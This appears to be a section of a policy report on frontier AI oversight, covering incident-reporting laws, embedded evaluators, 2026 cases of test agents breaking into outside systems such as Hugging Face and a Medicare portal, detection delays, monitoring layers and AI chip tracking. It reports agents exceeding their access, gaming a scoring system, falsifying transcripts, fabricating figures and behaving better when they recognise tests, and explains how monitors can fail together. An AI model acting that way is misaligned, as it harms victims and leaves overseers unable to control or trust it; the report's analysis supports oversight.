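China's rules depend on a service's public influence and have no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. It can inspect providers and require them to explain their training data and algorithms.

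The assessments focus on prohibited content, including political content, so officials may learn little from them about whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The measures also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without filing anything under the measures.

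| | Who must report | Main deadline | Outside check | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of models presumed to carry systemic risk, above 10^25 FLOP | 2 to 15 days after an incident, under the code | Commission can evaluate the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days after discovering an incident | None required | $1 million per violation |
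| New York, from 2027 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | Annual private audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Filing tied to the service's launch | Regulator reviews the filing and can inspect | Suspension of the service |

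### Two American rules that did not last

The US federal government once had a right to know about large training runs while they were under way. President Biden's order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests found. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second had to report its location and capacity. That capacity takes about 100,000 H100s, so the owner of the 20,000-chip machine would have had to report a training run above 10^26 FLOP but not the machine itself. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

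In January 2024 the department also proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rule would have required American cloud companies to establish who their foreign customers are, as banks have long had to do for their own customers. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. This would have helped the government detect forbidden uses at known sites, because a cloud company can see who is renting its chips even when the government cannot. The Biden administration left office without adopting the rule.

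The state laws do not fill the gap, because a developer can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP without telling California, New York or Illinois that it has begun.

### What self-reports miss

A report that nobody checks still has some uses. Officials learn which companies are building frontier models, what precautions they claim to take and whom to call in an emergency. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. An investigator who later finds a fault can compare it with what the company wrote at the time.

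Undeclared developers file no reports, so self-reporting cannot reveal them. It also misses anything outside the legal definition of an incident, which is narrow in California and New York. Their laws treat the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under these laws, a similar break-in that injured nobody would probably be reportable only if it caused harm on a catastrophic scale or the system had deceived its developer to escape monitoring. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The EU code is broader because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

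The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. If a company with poor monitoring takes 60 days to notice one, California's 15-day limit allows a detection lag of 75 days. New York's 3-day limit would reduce this to 63 days, but a shorter deadline doesn't reduce the 60 days the company takes to notice the incident.

Enforcement against small companies is another gap. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers. Even for large developers, the fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. By Becker's condition, a $1 million fine cannot deter a company that avoids losing $10 million in business by hiding an incident and keeps the money. The EU's maximum fine is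 much higher, at €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell a government what their company has left out of its reports. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who warn the state Attorney General, a federal authority or responsible colleagues about a serious danger. Employees can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has adopted similar protections, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies' models for the European Commission, has opened a whistleblower channel. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

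The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something dangerous has to rely on general labour law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not protect warnings about dangers that break no law. SB 53 also leaves independent evaluators off the list of people to whom employees can make protected reports.

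That omission may become important as companies admit more outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators and governments could lose a source of information even if the dismissals were justified.

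### Testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, in some cases before release. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Both bodies can discover abilities that a company missed or played down, but they cannot force a company to hand over a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to create another voluntary scheme for examining models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

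The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies to monitor themselves. Six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Because the audit reports go to the company's board, the government may learn only what the company chooses to share.

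The companies have made little of this public, and most of the deadlines are still ahead. Officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them from a White House statement. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have held the board committee's review.

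### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

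METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block publication. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

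OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

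The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic believes that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it examines or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

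Even an independent team can read only a limited amount of material. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell, a security specialist, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in large banks, but Krell replied that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR can publish alarming findings about Anthropic but cannot order the company to stop.

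### Small regulators, large firms

Information is more useful to a regulator that has enough skilled people to interpret it. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, who also did work other than supervising frontier models. The UK institute's budget was about £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For each company, that averages at least $200 million a year, more than twice the institute's budget.

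Regulators also see much less than the companies do. Anthropic's risk staff can study internal records of how a model was trained and what it did in tests, and METR's six researchers can now see much of the same material. The UK institute works mainly with the model itself. A Commission official currently has the documents a company has sent. After an incident, a Californian official receives the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and a note on whether the company was using the model internally.

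New York's levy on developers could help fund the office, whose budget will not depend entirely on general taxes. The levy does not solve the recruitment problem, because AI companies compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more.

### Action so far

Authorities have begun to question frontier AI developers, but AI-specific reporting laws have led to few known penalties against them. On 11 October, the European Commission was still reviewing replies to its August requests for information, and the requests did not establish any violation. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission told reporters it was "in close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The Commission does fine large technology companies under other laws. In July, it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaking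 EU competition rules for digital platforms.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Those powers come from general law, so American officials can sometimes demand answers without an AI statute, though usually after something has gone wrong. California's scheme is harder to judge because incident reports are exempt from public records law. The state's first annual summary, with company names removed, is due from January 2027.

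China has acted on a larger scale, but against a different kind of target. Its internet regulator said that the first phase of a 2025 campaign dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including some that offered generative AI without the required filing. Most were consumer apps and similar services, which officials can find by looking in an app store.

### The case against heavier reporting

The industry's main objections concern cost, competition and secrecy. Small companies often cannot afford the compliance departments that large ones can, so new rules may protect the companies that are already ahead. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety fears to obtain regulations that would serve as a "moat" against competitors. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports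 that the US vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Cost is a weak objection to the existing state laws. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the three states share most of their definitions, so a company can reuse much of its paperwork. All three also let a company satisfy the incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one. A company that already knows about an incident could write California's four-item report in an afternoon. Cost would be a stronger objection to annual audits of small developers, which no state requires.

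A broader duty to report could also overwhelm the regulator. Suppose an office can investigate 50 reports a year and a wider definition brings in 2,000, of which 20 are serious. If staff chose reports at random, they would investigate one serious case every two years on average. The narrow American definitions avoid this by excluding many warning signs. A regulator could keep more of the information by collecting brief reports on minor events and fully investigating only those that form a pattern.

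The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Companies could report confidentially to the government instead, but a government database containing several companies' secrets would attract spies. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records at the company and taking no copies away, much as METR's researchers work on laptops that Anthropic issues.

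## How are misbehaving AI systems noticed, and how quickly?

A duty to report incidents is useful only if someone notices them. The incidents of 2026 show who notices and how long it takes. Most involved agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Typically, a developer was testing an agent when it went beyond its task and entered someone else's computer system.

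The table lists the main cases. A dash marks a missing date or name, and the last column shows how many days passed between the act and the public learning of it.

| Case | Act | First to notice | Developer knew | Government knew | Public knew | Days from act to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July | 91 to 120 |
| Google's Gemini | May | — | — | — | September | 93 to 152 |
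| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | By June | Wiki moderators | — | — | 4 September | 66 or more |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | — | 16 July (break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 and 10 |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | — | By 25 September | 5 or fewer |
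| Agent enters a Spanish company | — | The company | — | By 17 September | By 17 September | — |
| Agents enter Indian organisations | — | Developers | — | By 15 October | 15 October | — |
| Agent targets Perplexity | — | Perplexity | — | — | December | — |

### Hugging Face: alerts that nobody acted on

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems, in test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first succeeded against Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They were running commands on its servers within twelve hours of that and copying its private source code after about 44 hours. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI.

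OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged the agents' activity inside the company's own network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were the intruders. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The company had taken nine days to learn what its agents had done, and the decisive evidence came from Hugging Face.

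OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour much earlier. Around 26 May, one team noticed agents leaving each other messages in a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the cyberattack tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

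OpenAI had collected the traces the agents left, and the failure came later, in recognising what they meant and responding. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. A better sensor would have made little difference on 27 June, because responders had already read the alert and traced it to the right tests. The discovery on 20 July came 55 days after the first sighting in May.

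### Medicare: 97 days in three parts

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next.

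OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, 83 days after the breach by Australian dates. It said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the total as 84 days because it uses the American date for the breach.

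The government accounted for the last 14 days of the delay. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and staff found the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September. Services Australia's head of information security meanwhile planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

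OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, so the delay probably did little harm. The delay would have mattered much more if the agent had taken something others could misuse. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which may add older cases to the table.

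### How much a deadline can save

Reporting deadlines usually start when an organisation becomes aware of a problem, so a deadline in the Medicare case could have shortened only the 29 days that OpenAI spent checking its findings. The table shows when Australia would have heard if each existing deadline had applied from 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date of notice | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
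| India's rule for cyber incidents, 6 hours | 12 August | 54 |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| What happened | 10 September | 83 |

Even the strictest of these rules would have left almost two-thirds of the delay in place.

Companies and regulators can also disagree about when a company became aware of an incident. In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI became aware on 20 July, its public statement a day later was within every limit in the table except India's six hours. If it became aware on 5 July, when responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service, a 15-day period would have ended the day before the statement. US Senator Josh Hawley accuses the company of knowing that its agents were out of control and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley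 Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the outside assessment of the incident did not determine when OpenAI became aware. A regulator could avoid some of this dispute by counting from the first alert that later proves to be connected to the incident, but companies would then have to report many false alarms.

Other misbehaviour triggers no deadline. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI promised to report such cases voluntarily and described six. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least two of them on 25 May (114 days before publication) and others on 9 July (69 days before) and 9 August (38 days before). In one of the May cases, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures for a Californian county.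 It failed to find the figures and made them up.

### Loud and quiet incidents

Victims tend to notice conspicuous agents. The German wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its moderators were deleting pages by June. Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an agent looking for credentials to its cloud computing account, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (December 2026). Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

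AI agents can, however, access systems without being noticed. On 15 October CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, warned that AI agents being tested had entered live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential business records. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that none of the organisations had noticed. In every case the developer found the access in an internal review and disclosed it. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* adds that Indian organisations must report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. For these organisations, that period began only when a developer told them.

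CERT-In now advises organisations to keep their logs for at least 180 days. In September, Services Australia used its logs to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had done in June. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days could not have checked that account and would have had to rely on it.

A victim that notices an intruder may still be unable to identify it. Spain's data protection authority received its first report of a breach attributed to an autonomous agent from the company that suffered the breach. In Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), the authority's deputy director cautions that the company's account needs further analysis, and that the use of a particular model in an attack does not mean its provider's systems were compromised. The developer is often better able to establish responsibility than the victim because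 it has records of what its agents did, but no developer has such records if criminals run the agent on their own machines.

Developers found many of the less visible cases only because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches while reviewing old training and test runs after that attack. If the attack had been less visible, the Medicare breach might still be unknown. Anthropic disclosed three breaches of its own on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. They had begun in April, during security tests in which a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. A May case involving Google's Gemini was not confirmed until September.

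### Evaluators, researchers and journalists

Outsiders have uncovered less than victims and developers have, but they have made public some things that companies kept to themselves. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted wiki pages and published their findings on 4 September. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' posts had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from visitors linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably known about the posts and shut the agents down. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company was not clearly obliged to, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the EU code's categories of serious incident well.

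Journalists revealed an incident at Meta in March. An AI agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without permission, and an employee who followed the advice exposed company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* credits the news site The Information with the first report. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

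Firms that test models under contract can also notice misbehavior. One such firm, Irregular, investigated a case in which an OpenAI model reached the internet through a configuration error and took control of an outside website. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents in the same test environment that involved other AI companies. An evaluator with several clients can spot a problem they share, but it can also cause one, as Irregular did when its own error exposed them all.

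Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

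Fortune (2026) reports that METR took no payment for this work, but that OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. The investigators looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the messages that agents had been leaving since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, so the investigators could not judge how well the company had responded to the early warnings.

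They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done. METR described the falsification as small in scale, and OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. OpenAI's claim is reassuring if true, because every later government inquiry would rely on the same logs. METR has since called for independent investigations to trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

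### Why the table gives no detection rate

The table contains only violations that somebody found, so it doesn't show the detection rate, which is the number of violations found divided by the number that occurred. Ten known cases could be ten out of 12, a detection rate of 83%, or ten out of 200, a rate of 5%. A rise in known cases can result from worse behaviour or from better monitoring. In August and September 2026, at least part of the increase came from developers searching old records.

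The delays in the table are also probably shorter than those for incidents overall, because cases with long delays have not come to light yet. Suppose half of all incidents surface after 10 days and half after 200. Someone who studies incidents from the past 180 days will see only those that surface quickly and calculate an average delay of 10 days, when the true average is 105.

Two independent searches can give an estimate of the total number of incidents, including those neither search found. Biologists count animals this way, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose developers' reviews find 20 incidents, victims find 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Victims have then noticed 4 of the developers' 20, or 20%. If they are equally likely to notice any incident, the 10 they found are also about 20% of the total, which would be about 50. The two lists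 contain 26 different incidents, so about 24 would remain unknown. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents and an overlap of m, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

The cases of 2026 do not meet the conditions for this calculation. The searches were not independent, because a victim's discovery at Hugging Face set off the developers' reviews. Victims are also much more likely to notice conspicuous incidents than subtle ones. In the Indian cases, victims noticed none of the incidents that developers later found, but this is weak evidence of how often victims notice such incidents if the number of cases is small. With six cases, for example, there would be about a one in 20 chance of victims noticing none even if the true rate were 39%.

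### What tests before release can miss

Developers and government institutes try to catch misbehaviour before a model's release by giving the model tasks in which it could misbehave and watching what it does. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use, and some models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in 2025 that signs of a model recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases over one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models misbehave less when they believe they are being tested.

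The more often a model recognises tests, the more those tests can understate its misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 7.9%, which is close enough to the truth to be useful. If it recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5% and may approve a model that misbehaves twenty times as often as they measured. The 2025 result is worrying mainly because of its direction, since it comes from one experimental run and does not show how often the models in use today recognise tests.

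Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. When it later gave models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. A government that sees only a test result needs to know how closely the test resembled ordinary use.

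Testers can also find evidence in the reasoning that many models write out while they work on a problem. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found that its models had been "highly explicit" in this text about their attempts to deceive the scoring system. Investigators could read what an agent was trying to do instead of guessing it from thousands of separate actions.

This source may become less informative as models change, because their reasoning may become harder for people to follow or the text may reflect less of what determines their behaviour. The worry has focused on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. In a letter to Sam Altman that month, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that changes at OpenAI had made Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception" than earlier models. The letter is a critic's summary of reports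 and contains no measurements of its own. But if the reports are right, the method that explained the July attack well would be less useful for explaining the next one.

### The developers' reply: several layers

Developers answer that they do not depend on any single test. OpenAI's plan after the July attack combines stricter isolation of test environments, security sensors, automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and staff on call around the clock. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June by making uncertainty a reason to stop.

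OpenAI offers some evidence that the layers work. It says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments with records of the attack, a second model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run tested. A real case also suggests improvement. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had disclosed the incident by 25 September. By comparison, the earlier Medicare breach took 54 days to reach the company's security records.

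The experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the attack and then tested it against the same attack. The improved monitoring could still miss an unfamiliar incident. The September case was new, but it is a single case. It became known because the monitoring or the staff caught it, so it does not show how often they miss similar incidents.

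Several layers of monitoring help most when they fail for different reasons. If three monitors each miss 20% of violations independently, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2³). If all three rely on the AI system's readable reasoning and that reasoning becomes uninformative, they may fail together, and the combined miss rate could be close to 20% or worse. OpenAI says that its security controls must be independent of one another.

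False alarms also limit the system. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 100,000, a billion runs produce 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at 30 minutes each takes 5,000 hours of staff time. Companies can use a second model to sort the alarms, but that model will dismiss some real ones. Without the false-alarm rate, OpenAI's claim that it would have caught the July attack is little help in estimating the cost of running the monitor every day.

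Outside audits could check these claims, and the evaluators now working inside AI companies may notice problems that staff have explained away. But their findings go to the company first, so a government may not learn of an incident any sooner. Speed matters because agents can work fast. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that reportedly got into the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. CERT-In found that criminals using such tools had cut the time from first access to final damage from days to a few hours. Only an automatic stop or a person already on duty can interrupt an attack at that speed, though a report to a ministry three days later can still warn other potential victims.

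A developer can measure its monitors more directly by planting harmless violations and counting how many the monitors catch. OpenAI plans regular automated checks of whether its security controls work. If the staff who run the monitors do not know which violations are planted, such checks give a detection rate for the kinds of violation the testers thought of. A regulator could ask for this rate and the false-alarm rate, and could have an outside evaluator choose the violations so that the developer cannot prepare for them.

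## Can AI chips be tracked after they are sold?

Monitors and evaluators can watch AI systems only on machines they know about. A government could look for other machines by tracking AI chips, which very few companies make. If it recorded every chip at the factory and each change of owner, it would know roughly how much computing power exists and who holds it. The United States has an immediate reason to try. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have apparently taken large numbers there anyway.

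### Counting new chips

Besides ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories, an advanced AI chip depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, so an auditor can check a chip designer's declared production against the memory makers' deliveries. Suppose a chip needs eight stacks and the memory makers deliver 8.8 million stacks for it in a year. That is enough for at most 1.1 million chips. If the designer declares 1 million, the auditor should ask about the other 800,000 stacks, which could supply at most 100,000 undeclared chips. Some of those stacks may be in storage or have failed in assembly.

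Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracking chips and less on searching for secret data centres. They argue that secret sites may be hard to detect and that developers can increasingly train one model across several smaller sites, whereas chips come through a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor.

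A factory can count its chips correctly and still sell them to a buyer acting for someone else. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The count also leaves out older chips and those from factories that do not take part, including China's own.

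### From the factory to the data centre

A chip registry would track each chip from the factory through its working life. The manufacturer would record the chip's serial number and first buyer. Distributors, carriers and data-centre operators would confirm each step up to installation. After that, the owner would report whenever the chip was sold, moved or scrapped.

Researchers have proposed several parts of this system. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certified distributors, approved carriers and digital shipping documents. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) propose a duty to notify the government of every export, re-export and change of ownership. They believe the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry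 and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could impose this duty under its existing powers.

Because owners can file false reports, inspectors also have to visit, but they can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a share m of the registered chips is missing and an inspector looks for n of them, chosen at random, the chance of discovering that at least one is missing is about 1 − (1 − m)^n. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 60 chips if 5% are missing, or about 300 if 1% are missing.

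The number of visits limits detection more than the number of chips checked per visit. If inspectors reach one site in ten each year, a site missing 5% of its chips has a 9.5% chance of being exposed that year. By Becker's condition, deterring the owner would require a fine of more than nine times the gain, even if the authority could also confiscate the gain.

Comparing records can reveal that chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The records don't show where the other 50,000 or so chips went. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

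### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification is a way to check on chips between visits. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Satellite navigation would be less suitable because its signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and are too easy to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

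Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is limited by

d ≤ 200t / 2 km

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from one of them 10 milliseconds after contacting it. Even if a cautious official assumes that the signal travelled by radio, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because the signal had to go there and back. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 1,900 km away and the mainland is farther, so the chip is in neither place.

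Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so a chip 200 km away may appear to be 1,000 km away. A genuine reply cannot make a chip appear closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A short delay is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby.

The method is less useful near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. That leaves almost no room for ordinary network delays.

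### Silent chips

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the network cannot reply to a location check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) warns that measuring signal delay therefore reveals little about where chips are during shipping and storage. This is a serious gap because chips usually go missing in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A registry could narrow the gap by setting a deadline for each exported chip's first reply.

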